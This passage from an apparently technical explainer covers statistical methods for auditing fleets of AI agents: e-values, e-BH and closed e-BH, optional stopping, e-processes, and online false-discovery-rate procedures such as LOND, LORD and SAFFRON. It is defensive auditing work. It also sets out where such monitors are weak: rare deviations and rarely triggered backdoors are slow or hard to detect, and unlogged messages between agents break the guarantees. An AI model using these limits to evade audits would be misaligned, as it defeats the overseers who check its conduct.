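| Benjamini–Hochberg | Independence or positive dependence | 66 | 3 |

E-BH does no better here than Benjamini–Yekutieli, which Wang shows is itself e-BH with a particular calibrator. In this fleet, that calibrator divides the range from zero to about 0.005 into 10,000 equal slices and gives a p-value in slice r an e-value of 200,000/r. A p-value of 0.0004 gets an e-value of about 255, far more than the calibrator κp^(κ−1) can give. But every p-value above about 0.005 gets an e-value of zero, so an auditor could not carry moderate evidence forward into a later audit. The likelihood ratio matches this calibrator's power in the example and can keep growing as new records arrive.

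Madras and colleagues added e-BH to existing methods of searching for patterns in a model's behaviour. This brought the FDR down to around the 10% target but reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36% for the same number of queries. Some of that loss probably came from setting aside half of the queries for testing. Their own method, DISCO, recovers some of the lost power.

### Boosting

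e-BH ignores much of an e-value's expected value. In the fleet of 10,000, it treats an e-value of 19 exactly like one of zero, because no agent can be flagged with an e-value below 20. It also ignores any excess over the highest threshold an e-value has passed. If the auditor knows how an honest agent's e-value is distributed, they can multiply the e-value by a constant chosen so that the part e-BH uses has an expected value of 1 for an honest agent. Wang and Ramdas call this boosting.

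Boosting in this form remains valid under any dependence, but the gain varies. At α = 0.05, it multiplies e-values calibrated with κ = 0.5 by 6.32, which raises the e-value of 25 in the earlier example to 158. For a likelihood ratio between two normal distributions three standard deviations apart, the factor is only 1.37. In the example with 960 changes, it is about 1.14, which hardly changes the list.

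If the auditor also assumes positive dependence, the condition on boosted e-values is weaker. For each threshold t that e-BH uses, the probability that an honest agent's boosted e-value reaches t must be at most 1/t. The boosting factors rise to 8.94 for the calibrated e-values and 7.88 for the normal ones. With the example's factor of about 7.9, an auditor using e-BH accuses about 66 deviating agents and three honest ones, the same as with Benjamini–Hochberg. The difference in power in the table therefore comes almost entirely from the different assumptions about dependence.

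Earlier work used conditional calibration to adjust the p-value threshold in the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) applies it to e-BH. For each agent, the auditor assumes that it is honest and works out how all the e-values in the fleet would then vary, given a suitable summary of the data. This shows how much of the permitted error e-BH leaves unused, and the auditor raises the agent's e-value accordingly. With this method, the auditor never accuses fewer agents than with e-BH alone. But it requires a model of the joint behaviour of the whole fleet, and auditors often use e-BH because they have no such model.

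### Closed e-BH

E-BH can also be improved without new assumptions. The simplest refinement, described in *E-Values For Multiplicity Control In Multiverse Analysis* (2026), first averages the e-values. If the average is at most 1/α, the auditor flags no agents. Otherwise the auditor runs e-BH at level αm/(m − 1). When α is 5%, this level is 7.5% for three agents but only 5.0005% for 10,000.

*Bringing closure to FDR control* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) proposed closed e-BH, which improves on both. The auditor considers every set of agents that could be the honest ones and calculates what share of the proposed list would be false if that set were. The list passes only if, for every set, that share is at most α times the set's average e-value. One of these sets is the actual set of honest agents, so the actual false share of a passing list is at most α times that set's average. That average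 is itself an e-value, so its expected value is at most 1 and the FDR is at most α.

Suppose three agents have e-values of 60, 39 and 11, and α = 0.05. The e-BH thresholds are 60, 30 and 20, so e-BH accuses the first two agents. Closed e-BH accuses all three, because every possible set of honest agents has an average e-value above the threshold for that set. If all three were honest, every accusation would be false and the threshold would be 20, and their average is 36.7. If two were honest, the threshold would be 13.3, and the lowest possible average is 25. If one were honest, the threshold would be 6.7, and the lowest e-value is 11.

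The third agent's e-value of 11 would not justify an accusation in a single test at the 5% level. E-BH never accuses an agent with an e-value that low, which may matter if accusations carry penalties. The auditor can instead use the same averages to limit the FWER, and can choose to do so after seeing the results. An agent can then be accused only if every set that contains it has an average of at least 20. In the example, the first two agents meet this condition, so the auditor could penalise them and only investigate the third.

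Checking every set directly would be impossible for a large fleet, but the check only needs the smallest e-values inside and outside the list. Xu, Fischer and Ramdas's algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to m³, which could still be about a trillion for 10,000 agents.

The same approach improves procedures based on p-values. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) compares the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure with its closed version on real and simulated data. On the three largest data sets, with 4,289 to 7,128 tests each, the closed version made 5% to 12% more discoveries at a 5% limit. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) makes the same comparison for Benjamini–Hochberg under positive dependence, where the closed version made 2% to 5% more discoveries on those data sets. The gains are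 largest when many null hypotheses are false, so an auditor of a mostly honest fleet should expect smaller gains.

Closed e-BH leaves little room for improvement without extra information. *Admissibility and Complete Classes for False Discovery Rate Control with E-values* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves that for any α below 50%, no procedure valid for all e-values can always accuse every agent that closed e-BH accuses and sometimes accuse more. A different procedure can still do better in a particular fleet. The paper also shows how to replace the plain averages with weighted ones, for example by giving more weight to agents that looked suspicious in an earlier screening.

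### Every FDR procedure as e-BH

The proof for e-BH requires only that the honest agents' expected values add up to at most m. Some can exceed 1 if the others are small enough, so the individual numbers need not be valid e-values. Numbers that meet this condition on the sum are called compound e-values. *Asymptotic and compound e-values* (2024) proves that every procedure that controls the FDR is equivalent to e-BH applied to some set of compound e-values.

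The construction works for any procedure with an FDR of at most α. If the procedure accuses R of m agents, each accused agent is assigned the number m/(αR) and every other agent is assigned zero. The honest agents' numbers add up to m/α times the false discovery proportion, so their expected total is at most m. Since m/(αR) is exactly the value e-BH requires to accuse R agents, e-BH reproduces the list. In the audit of ten agents, where Benjamini–Hochberg accused five, each of the five would receive 10/(0.05 × 5) = 40.

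This equivalence has helped statisticians improve other procedures, although it does not make e-BH more powerful, since the construction starts from a list that another procedure has already produced. In *Tiny but uniform improvements of adaptive BH procedures via compound e-values*, Ignatiadis, Wang and Ramdas (2026) found that most estimates of the share of true null hypotheses are implicitly compound e-values. They used this to slightly improve most versions of Benjamini–Hochberg that rely on such estimates.

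It also gives auditors a way to combine lists. Suppose an audit depends on random calibration runs, and five repetitions on the same records produce somewhat different lists of accused agents. The auditor can run each repetition with a 2.5% limit, convert its list into compound e-values, average them for each agent and apply e-BH at 5%. If each list contains 100 of the 10,000 agents, an accused agent gets an e-value of 4,000 in that repetition and the others get 0. An agent accused in three of the five repetitions averages 2,400, which is enough for a final list of 100. An agent accused in two averages 1,600, which is enough only if the final list has at least 125 names.

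## Optional stopping: testing while evidence is still arriving

Most of the tests described so far assume that the auditor decides in advance how long each record will be and analyses it once. But agents' logs keep growing as they work, so an auditor can check the evidence every week and stop when it looks strong enough. Statisticians call this optional stopping. It produces extra false accusations with ordinary p-values, because these are valid only if the results did not influence when the auditor stopped.

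Suppose an accuser tests an agent's growing record every month and accuses the agent the first time the p-value is 0.05 or less. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied how quickly the false positive rate rises under this kind of repeated testing with binomial, normal and exponential data. The table takes its rates from a 1978 guide, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, and they assume normally distributed measurements and equally spaced tests. The last column applies these rates to the 9,900 honest agents in the fleet of 10,000.

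| Looks at the data | Chance of accusing an honest agent | Honest agents accused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 495 |
| 5 | 14% | 1,390 |
| 10 | 19% | 1,880 |
| 20 | 25% | 2,480 |
| 100 | 37% | 3,660 |
| 1,000 | 53% | 5,250 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 9,900 |

The chance of a false accusation rises slowly because successive looks share most of their data, but it never stops rising. By the time a record has grown a hundredfold, 99% of it is new, and the test statistic has a correlation of only 0.1 with its earlier value. Each hundredfold growth therefore gives the accuser a nearly independent 5% chance of accusing an honest agent. If the checking never ends, the accuser will eventually accuse the agent. This happens at any fixed significance level, including the Bonferroni level of 0.000005, although it may take an extremely long time.

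The problem is also serious with realistic amounts of data. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), written for companies that compare versions of a website, reports simulations of several stopping rules. Each rule more than doubled the false-positive rate with 10,000 observations.

It is hard to tell from the data alone whether an accuser kept testing until the p-value fell below 0.05. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that someone who wants to avoid suspicion can wait for a p-value of 0.04 instead of stopping just below 0.05. So a reader needs to know how the accuser decided when to stop.

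An accuser who fixes the number of looks in advance can offset the extra chances of a false positive by using a stricter significance level for each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks at a level of 1.07% each keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. If the tenth look is nearly significant and the accuser takes an unplanned eleventh, the overall rate is no longer 5%.

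### Evidence that stays valid under repeated checking

An auditor who uses an e-process doesn't need to decide in advance how many times to check the evidence. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever the auditor stops, so its expected value at that moment is at most 1 if the agent is honest. The product of likelihood ratios for the coding agent, updated after every change the agent submits, is an e-process.

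The auditor's rule for stopping must define a stopping time, which means that the auditor can always tell from the information so far whether to stop. "Stop when the evidence first reaches 20" and "stop when the budget runs out" both meet this requirement. "Stop on the day the evidence is at its highest" does not, because nobody can identify that day until later.

Ville's inequality limits how often an honest agent's evidence ever becomes large. If E₁, E₂, … is an e-process, then under the null hypothesis

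P(E_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

To see why, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit, bets against an honest agent, and stops on first reaching 20 units. This rule defines a stopping time, so the gambler's final wealth is an e-value and has at most a 1/20 chance of reaching 20. This bound covers all looks together, so the auditor can check after every action for as long as the agent runs, and the wealth will ever reach 20 for at most 5% of honest agents on average.

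This protection can require very little extra data. Suppose the coding agent skips 4% of tests instead of the claimed 2%. A single statistical test at the 5% level, planned in advance, needs roughly 400 changes to have 80% power. The e-process needs about the same number on average to reach 20, and an auditor who keeps watching will eventually catch the cases that take longer.

Ville's inequality also allows the auditor to accuse a single agent whose evidence reached 20 last month and has since fallen. But the peak is not an e-value. An honest agent's peak may reach 20 with probability 1/20, 200 with probability 1/200 and so on, which would make its expected value infinite. The auditor therefore can't use peaks in e-BH, which needs e-values.

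### Monitoring many agents at once

Gauthier and colleagues monitor agents that act in rounds. After each round, the monitor multiplies the evidence against each agent by a likelihood ratio that compares a suspected policy with the target policy in that agent's situation. With n agents, the monitor limits the FWER to α by raising an alarm only when an agent's evidence reaches n/α, which is the Bonferroni correction applied to Ville's inequality.

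To limit the FDR instead, the monitor applies e-BH to the current evidence after every round and stops the whole audit the first time it flags any agent. All the agents share this stopping time, so their evidence values at that moment are valid e-values. In the fleet of 10,000 with a 5% limit, the audit could end when one agent reaches 200,000, two reach 100,000 or a hundred reach 2,000. The FWER rule always requires an agent to reach 200,000, so its first alarm never comes before the FDR rule's. An auditor who wants a longer list could instead stop when e-BH first flags 100 agents.

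If the agent follows the suspected policy, the expected number of rounds for its evidence to reach a threshold b is at most (ln b + C)/K. K is the average growth per round in the logarithm of the evidence, with each situation weighted by how often the agent meets it, and C is the largest change in that logarithm that one action can cause. A deviation that appears in one situation out of a hundred therefore takes about a hundred times as long to detect as one of the same strength that appears everywhere.

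In their experiments with several simultaneous tests, Gauthier and colleagues use a different null hypothesis, for cases where the monitor knows the payoffs of a game but not the players' policies. The hypothesis is that the game is in equilibrium, meaning no player could gain on average by switching to another action. After each round, the monitor compares a player's payoff with what each alternative action would have earned.

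A game with two players and two actions each gives four hypotheses. With an error limit of 20%, the FWER rule rejects a hypothesis when the evidence against it reaches 20, while e-BH, the FDR rule, can also reject two hypotheses when the evidence against each reaches 10. Over 300 runs in which both players were slightly out of equilibrium, the FDR rule was on average 1.15 times as fast as the FWER rule. When both players followed the equilibrium, the FWER rule raised a false alarm in 1% of runs, partly because the monitor placed small bets. With bets eight times as large, the rate was 15.3%, which is within the limit.

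The FDR rule had a larger advantage over the FWER rule in a rock-paper-scissors game with 20 players and 60 hypotheses. Fifteen players chose the three actions equally often, and the other five chose rock 60% of the time. The first alarm came after an average of 2,025 rounds with the FWER rule and 1,248 with the FDR rule. When the monitor used the first 50 rounds to pick the ten most suspicious hypotheses and tested only those on later rounds, the averages fell to 1,438 and 802.

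However, most of the alarms concerned the 15 players who chose evenly. Paper earns more against opponents who favour rock, so these players could have gained by switching to it. The alarms were correct as findings about equilibrium, but would be false as accusations of departing from an even policy. A monitor that knew the even policy could use likelihood ratios instead. If it also guessed the suspected policy correctly, the natural logarithm of the evidence against a player who favours rock would grow by about 0.15 per round. The evidence would reach the FWER threshold of 100 after about 31 rounds, and the monitor would accuse players who chose evenly only by chance.

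Gauthier and colleagues tested the likelihood-ratio method in two grid games. In a soccer game on a 5×4 grid, the attacker mixed an equilibrium policy with a timid one that usually avoided moving towards the goal. They adjusted the target policy to give every action at least a 1% chance, because an action with a probability of zero would have ended the test immediately. Detection time scaled with the inverse square of the timid policy's share, as their theory predicts, so an agent that deviates half as much takes about four times as long to detect.

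The other game had three predators and one prey on a 10×10 grid. One predator was supposed to move at random but gave some weight to chasing the prey. The monitor did not know this weight, so it averaged the evidence over five guesses between 0.1 and 0.9. The detection time still followed the inverse-square pattern. Both experiments tested a single suspect against a threshold of 20, so they measure how fast the method works but not the FDR across many agents.

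### When one agent's record reveals another's future

The rules for stopping a whole fleet are easy to get wrong. Gauthier and colleagues thank their reviewers for finding a mistake in their original e-BH procedure. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) describe a subtler problem in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*. Evidence against an agent may be an e-value for every stopping rule that uses only that agent's record, but not for a rule that also uses other agents' records, such as stopping when e-BH produces a list of flagged agents.

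The counterexample has two streams of fair coin tosses. The evidence against the first coin starts at 1, and the auditor multiplies it by 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, which is a fair bet. The second stream shows the first coin's tosses one step early. After one toss, the auditor checks the second stream and stops immediately if the first coin's next toss will be tails, but waits for that toss before stopping if it will be heads.

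| First toss | Next toss | Auditor's choice | Evidence on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Wait | 2.25 |
| Heads | Tails | Stop now | 1.5 |
| Tails | Heads | Wait | 0.75 |
| Tails | Tails | Stop now | 0.5 |

Each row has a probability of one quarter, so the evidence averages 1.25 even though the coin is fair. The auditor takes the second bet only when it is sure to win.

This kind of leak does not affect FWER control with the threshold n/α. Ville's inequality applies to the highest value the evidence ever reaches, so no stopping rule can increase an honest agent's chance of reaching the threshold. But the e-BH proof relies on an honest agent's evidence having an expected value of at most 1, and the leak can raise it above 1. The inverse of the stopped evidence is still a valid p-value, so e-BH is equivalent to running Benjamini–Hochberg on p-values with arbitrary dependence.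 At worst, the FDR limit grows by a factor equal to the Benjamini–Yekutieli divisor, which is about 9.8 for 10,000 agents.

Wang and colleagues give a condition that rules out the problem. Given the situations that the agents face in a round, their actions in that round must be independent of earlier rounds. Actions within the same round can depend on each other in any way, and earlier actions can influence which situations arise. Evidence accumulated round by round is then valid under stopping rules that use the whole fleet's records. The auditor can even look at the next round's situations before deciding whether to stop. The condition is unnecessary if the agents' records are independent of one another.

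Agents that communicate can satisfy the condition if the auditor records enough of each situation. A language-model agent's next action usually depends only on the text in its context, including messages from other agents, and a fresh random draw. If the log contains all this text and the claimed policy gives the correct action probabilities for it, other agents' earlier records don't help predict the action.

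The condition can fail if the log omits messages between agents. Suppose a purchasing agent opens the browser only when a colleague asks it to, which happens at random in 10% of sessions. The auditor tests the agent against a rate of 10% but doesn't log the requests. The colleague's record may then predict the purchasing agent's next action. Shared random seeds and stored replies can have the same effect, because one agent's past output may determine another's next action.

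Logs can also arrive out of order. For example, a colleague's log may quote something the purchasing agent did and reach the auditor a day before the purchasing agent's own log. Wang and colleagues warn that such asynchronous data can break the condition. An auditor can avoid this by waiting for all the logs from a round before updating the evidence or deciding whether to stop.

### Accusations that later evidence weakens

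The guarantee for stopped e-BH covers one list at one stopping time, and does not automatically extend to a list accumulated over many audits. Suppose an auditor starts afresh every month and each time accuses 95 deviating agents and five honest ones. The same deviating agents may appear every month, while the honest ones appear by chance and are mostly new. After a year, the accumulated list could contain 95 deviating agents and 60 honest ones, so 39% of its accusations would be false, compared with 5% in each monthly list.

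If evidence carries over from month to month, the auditor can safely keep agents accused in earlier months on the list by freezing each agent's evidence when e-BH first accuses it. The moment of first accusation is a stopping time, so the frozen evidence is an e-value if the auditor has ruled out leaks between records. That evidence met e-BH's threshold at the time, and the threshold falls as the list grows. The accumulated list is at least as long as the earlier one, so the evidence still meets the threshold and the proof for e-BH applies to the accumulated list.

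This argument does not cover a list based on the highest evidence reached against each agent at any time. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that auditors should be able to use such a list. Suppose there are two agents and the FDR limit is 5%. E-BH then accuses both agents if each has evidence of at least 20, or one alone if it has at least 40. In March the evidence is 30 against the first agent and 10 against the second. In April it is 10 against the first and 30 against the second. E-BH accuses neither agent in either month. If the auditor had stopped collecting data on the first agent in March, both would have had evidence of 30 in April, and e-BH would have accused both. Tavyrikov and colleagues call a procedure carefree if collecting more data can never remove an accusation.

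The evidence against an agent can fall quickly even when the agent is deviating. In one episode of Gauthier and colleagues' predator game, the evidence against the suspect reached 30.2, then fell to 4.5 within two moves. An auditor who dropped the accusation then would have cleared a deviating agent.

Using peaks is safe if the agents are independent, because the inverse of each peak is a valid p-value and the procedure becomes Benjamini–Hochberg. With dependent agents, the FDR can exceed its limit. Tavyrikov and colleagues show this with two honest agents whose evidence starts at zero with probability 1 − 2α and at 1/(2α) otherwise. Each round has three equally likely outcomes: the first agent's evidence doubles and the second's halves, the reverse happens, or both halve. The two peaks tend to come at different times, but a list based on peaks combines them as if they had occurred together.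 In a million simulated runs, the FDR was about 1.08α, or 5.4% for a 5% limit. For two agents it cannot exceed 1.5α, but the bound grows with the number of agents.

Tavyrikov and colleagues restore the guarantee by applying a function called an adjuster to each peak. One adjuster replaces a peak of x with √x − 1. This is equivalent to dividing the initial unit of money among many accounts, each of which cashes out permanently when the evidence reaches a preset target. For an honest agent, the chance of reaching a target y is at most 1/y, and an account that reaches it pays y times its initial stake, so all the accounts together pay at most 1 on average. The total never falls, so this bound holds whenever the auditor stops, even if information about the future has leaked through other agents' records. Wang and colleagues recommend adjusters when their own condition fails or the auditor cannot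 check it.

Adjusting the peaks delays detection considerably. In the coding-agent example, a typical deviating agent joins a list of 100 names after about 960 changes without adjustment, when its peak reaches 2,000. With the adjuster √x − 1, the peak must reach about four million, which takes about 1,920 changes. A second adjuster in the paper, (x − 1 − ln x)/(ln x)², requires a peak of about 320,000 and 1,600 changes. Tavyrikov and colleagues also simulated 200 correlated tests and found that adjusting reduced power appreciably, although the unadjusted peaks stayed within the FDR limit.

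An auditor who only wants to keep earlier accusations can freeze the evidence without any drawback. Adjusters are more useful when the auditor suspects that one agent's record may help predict what another will do. Neither method requires an investigator to ignore later records, which may help clear an honest agent.

### Tests of single AI systems

Researchers have applied sequential tests to language models and agents, but usually to one system at a time. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model still behaves like an approved version. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a program scores each answer on a property such as toxicity. The auditor uses a small neural network, trained on earlier scores, to place bets on how the two versions' next scores will differ. The auditor reports a change if the winnings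 reach 20 times the starting stake, which corresponds to a 5% error limit.

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three models and saved ten altered versions of each. With 2,000 samples, the test detected even the altered versions of Llama 3 that were closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples. They warn that the test may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger.

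The test can also allow small changes, which helps avoid accusing a provider of misconduct for a harmless change in settings. The auditor chooses a tolerance and reduces the payoff of every bet, so betting is profitable only if the versions differ by more than the tolerance. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the difference that new sampling settings produced in Llama 3, and the test still detected all five versions they had trained on unrelated tasks. At two higher tolerances, one version that should have passed failed in 3 of 24 runs, or 12.5%. This does not clearly contradict the 5% limit, since a test with a 5% failure rate would produce three or more failures in 24 runs about 12% of the time.

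The limit applies to one pair of models, however long the auditor watches them, and not to a whole fleet.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor use earlier results to choose the next test cases. They test two opposing null hypotheses. The model's null hypothesis is that the system performs well enough on every group of cases above a certain size, so rejecting it shows that the system has a weakness. The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's search will settle, within a fixed number of cases, on a group where the system does not perform well enough. Rejecting that hypothesis means that the system has passed this particular audit.

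At most one of these hypotheses can be true, so the auditor can test each at the 5% level and keep the FWER for the pair at 5% without a Bonferroni correction. The auditor cannot usefully test the second hypothesis before spending the budget, because a search that has found nothing might still succeed. Zhou and colleagues prove that before then, no valid test of the second hypothesis has more power than its permitted error rate.

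An audit can be short if the auditor correctly guesses where the system is weak. Suppose the required accuracy is 83% and the auditor suspects, correctly, that the system is only 58% accurate on one group of cases. By betting on that rate, the auditor would need about 17 cases from the group on average to reach evidence of 20. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with science questions, an auditor who knew where the weakness was could finish in 15 to 25 cases.

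They also audited a language-model system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The most successful method allowed for a learning period by spreading its bets over different times when the search might find a weakness.

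In the simulations, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a weakness. Each auditor's null hypothesis concerns only that auditor's search, so these passes are not statistical errors. But a reader could easily mistake a pass for proof that the system is reliable.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors individual runs of an agent to stop those that will end in a wrong answer. Another model, called a verifier, scores the run after each step, and E-valuator uses these scores to estimate a likelihood ratio between unsuccessful and successful runs. The null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so a flag predicts failure and does not show that the agent has departed from its claimed policy.

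Because the likelihood ratio is only an estimate, Ville's inequality doesn't guarantee the error rate. Sadhuka and colleagues instead record the highest value of the ratio in each successful calibration run and choose a threshold that few successful runs would ever exceed. With their settings, a 5% limit on false alarms requires at least 116 successful calibration runs.

E-valuator was tested on six datasets and three agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, it flagged 78% of unsuccessful runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's scores directly flagged 84% of unsuccessful runs but 60% of successful ones. On a set of mathematics problems with a 30% limit, E-valuator stopped unsuccessful runs after an average of 5.5 steps, compared with at least 6.8 for the other methods.

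These false-alarm rates are the share of successful runs that get flagged. The share of flags that are false also depends on how many runs succeed. If 900 of 1,000 runs were going to succeed, E-valuator would flag 279 successful runs and 78 unsuccessful ones at the rates measured on HotpotQA, so 78% of its flags would be false. If only half were going to succeed, 28% of its flags would be false.

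An auditor can control the FDR with evidence from any of the three methods. Richter and colleagues' test and Zhou and colleagues' test of the model's null hypothesis both produce e-processes, so an auditor could run either on every system in a fleet and apply e-BH at a common stopping time, after checking for leaks between records. For E-valuator, the auditor could rank each completed run's highest likelihood ratio against the highest ratios from successful calibration runs. This gives each run a conformal p-value, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can then limit the share of false alarms among the flagged runs.

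## Online procedures for accusations decided one at a time

An auditor cannot run the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure without every p-value from the fleet, and some fleets never stop growing. A marketplace for AI agents may receive new agents every day and have to admit or suspend each one before the next arrives, without knowing how many will come. Statisticians call testing under these conditions online testing.

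Rerunning the procedure each time an agent arrives does not work, because it can reverse old verdicts. Suppose the smallest p-value among the first ten agents is 0.004 and the others are unremarkable. With a 5% limit, the threshold for a lone accusation is 0.005, so the auditor suspends the agent. After ten more unremarkable agents arrive, the threshold drops to 0.0025, and the auditor would have to reinstate the agent even though nothing about it had changed.

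The procedures below test each agent once and never withdraw an accusation. An auditor who tests sessions as they happen but accuses agents needs to limit the FDR for both sessions and agents. *Online multi-layer FDR control* (2025) develops a method for controlling the FDR over several groupings of a stream of tests at once.

### Spending and earning a budget

The simplest online method, alpha-spending, divides the permitted error α among the agents in advance. The auditor picks nonnegative numbers γ₁, γ₂, … that add up to 1 and tests the t-th agent at level αγ_t. This is a Bonferroni correction with unequal shares. It controls the FWER under any dependence and for any number of agents, but the shares must shrink towards zero, and correct accusations do not slow the decline.

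Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing in 2008 to change that. The auditor starts with a budget, often called alpha-wealth. Each test subtracts from it, and each accusation adds to it. Suppose the budget starts at 0.025, each test subtracts 0.001 and each accusation adds 0.025. After ten tests without an accusation, 0.015 is left. If the eleventh test leads to an accusation, the budget rises to 0.039, and the auditor can run more tests or less strict ones. As with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a longer list of accusations is allowed to contain more false ones.

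Javanmard and Montanari (2015) pointed out in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* that Foster and Stine's rule controls only the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false accusations divided by the expected number of accusations. The marginal FDR can be very different from the FDR. Suppose half of all streams end with one accusation, which is false, and the other half end with 99 accusations, all correct. On average, 0.5 of 50 accusations are false, so the marginal FDR is 1%, but the FDR is 50%.

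### LOND

Javanmard and Montanari proposed two procedures that control the FDR itself. In the first, LOND, the level depends on the number of earlier accusations, D:

α_t = αγ_t(D + 1)

The procedure is easiest to justify when each honest agent's p-value is valid whatever happened before. Suppose an honest agent arrives when the list has D names. The auditor accuses it with probability at most αγ_t(D + 1). If accused, the agent adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false discovery proportion, because the list has at least D + 1 names from then on. Its expected addition is therefore at most αγ_t, and the expected additions of all the honest agents sum to at most α. This bound on the false discovery rate also holds under positive dependence.

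The test levels depend heavily on the choice of γ_t. With γ_t = 6/(π²t²) and α = 0.05, the first test has a level of 0.03. The 1,000th has a level of 0.00000003 if the auditor has made no accusations, and 0.0000016 after 50. The default series documented in Bioconductor, an archive of free statistical software, falls more slowly. It gives the first test a level of only 0.0027, but the 1,000th has a level of 0.0000019 after no accusations and 0.000098 after 50.

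Auditors catch fewer deviating agents when they must decide on each agent without knowing what comes later. Suppose the fleet of 10,000 arrives in random order, with 100 deviating agents and the same normally distributed test statistics as before. LOND would catch roughly eight of the deviating agents with the slower series and about one with the steeper series. Bonferroni would catch 11 and Benjamini–Hochberg 35, but both require the auditor to know that there will be 10,000 agents, and Benjamini–Hochberg also requires waiting for the last of them.

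### LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS

LOND has a weakness that shows up in long streams. An accusation multiplies the later levels, but those levels keep falling according to the agent's place in the whole stream. In Javanmard and Montanari's second procedure, LORD, each accusation starts the series afresh. In the improved version now in common use, LORD++, the level is

α_t = w₀γ_t + (α − w₀)γ_(t−τ₁) + α(γ_(t−τ₂) + γ_(t−τ₃) + …)

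where w₀ is the starting budget, at most α, and τ₁, τ₂, … are the positions of the earlier accusations. Suppose the auditor has made 50 accusations, one every 20 tests, the latest ten tests ago. With the slower series, the 1,000th agent's level is about 0.0006, six times what LOND would give. The levels spent so far never add up to more than α times the number of accusations, or α if there are none.

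SAFFRON adds Storey's idea of estimating the share of honest agents. The auditor sets a cut-off λ, often 0.5. A test with a p-value at or below λ uses none of the error budget, and a test with a larger p-value uses its level divided by 1 − λ, which is double its level when λ = 0.5. If every agent is honest, about half the p-values fall on each side of 0.5, so the average test uses an amount equal to its level. If half the agents deviate and nearly all of their p-values fall below 0.5, the average test uses about half as much. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses SAFFRON to keep a running list of ways an intervention has changed a model.

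However, SAFFRON deducts too much from the auditor's error budget when honest agents' p-values tend to be large. If the claim is that an agent opens the browser in at most 10% of sessions and it does so in 3%, its p-value will usually be close to 1, and SAFFRON deducts double for it. ADDIS corrects this by ignoring p-values above a second cut-off, so it deducts nothing for agents that look very innocent.

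According to *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021), the refinements SAFFRON and ADDIS improve slightly on LORD when deviations are plentiful, typically more than half of all tests. Few marketplaces should have that high a rate of deviation.

### When one agent's result helps predict the next

Javanmard and Montanari proved in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) that a broad class of alpha-investing rules controls the FDR if the honest agents' p-values are independent of all the others. The standard guarantees for LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS also assume independence. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the LORD and SAFFRON guarantees to a form of positive dependence.

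Dependence is more dangerous here than in a single audit because one false accusation can make the next more likely. If a shared grader is too severe one week, an honest agent may get a low p-value and be accused. That accusation raises the significance levels for the next agents, whose p-values are also too low because the same grader scored them. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, simulated streams of 500 tests in which neighbouring results were correlated. SAFFRON's FDR far exceeded the 5% limit. LORD++ stayed within it, but no theorem guarantees that it always will under such dependence.

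If the dependence lasts for only a limited number of tests, the auditor can wait that many tests before letting an accusation raise later levels. Rebjock and colleagues prove that this controls a version of the marginal FDR. If the p-values can depend on each other in any way, the auditor can divide LOND's t-th level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. This divisor is about 7.5 for the 1,000th test and keeps growing.

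E-values avoid that divisor. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) introduced e-LOND, which accuses the t-th agent if its e-value is at least 1/(αγ_t(D + 1)). An accused honest agent adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false discovery proportion, and the threshold ensures that 1/(D + 1) is at most αγ_t times the agent's e-value. The limit therefore holds under any dependence, for the same reason as in e-BH.

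With the slower series, accusing the 1,000th agent requires an e-value of about 519,000 if there have been no earlier accusations, or about 10,200 if there have been 50. The coding agent that skips 4% of tests instead of 2% would reach these values after about 1,660 and 1,160 changes, respectively.

Zhang and colleagues' e-LORD sets each test's level during the stream by multiplying a chosen fraction of the remaining budget by D + 1, where D is the number of earlier accusations. Accusations therefore raise later levels, but they never refill the budget. The auditor can vary the fraction in response to earlier results, and Zhang and colleagues lower it after an accusation and raise it after a test without one. This flexibility requires each honest agent's e-value to average at most 1 given the earlier results, which may not hold if agents share a grader. Their e-SAFFRON also leaves the budget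 unchanged after tests with large e-values.

They compared these methods on the number of New York taxi passengers in each half-hour from July 2014 to January 2015, a period with five known disruptions, including a marathon and a snowstorm. With a 10% limit, the results were:

| Procedure | Half-hours flagged | Outside the known disruptions |
|---|---|---|
| e-LOND | 33 | 6.1% |
| e-LORD | 47 | 8.5% |
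| e-SAFFRON | 46 | 8.7% |

Some of e-LORD's advantage over e-LOND may come from a better series γ_t rather than from adapting to results. If the auditor always allocates the same fraction of the remaining error budget, e-LORD is identical to e-LOND with a particular choice of γ_t.

### Recovering unused evidence

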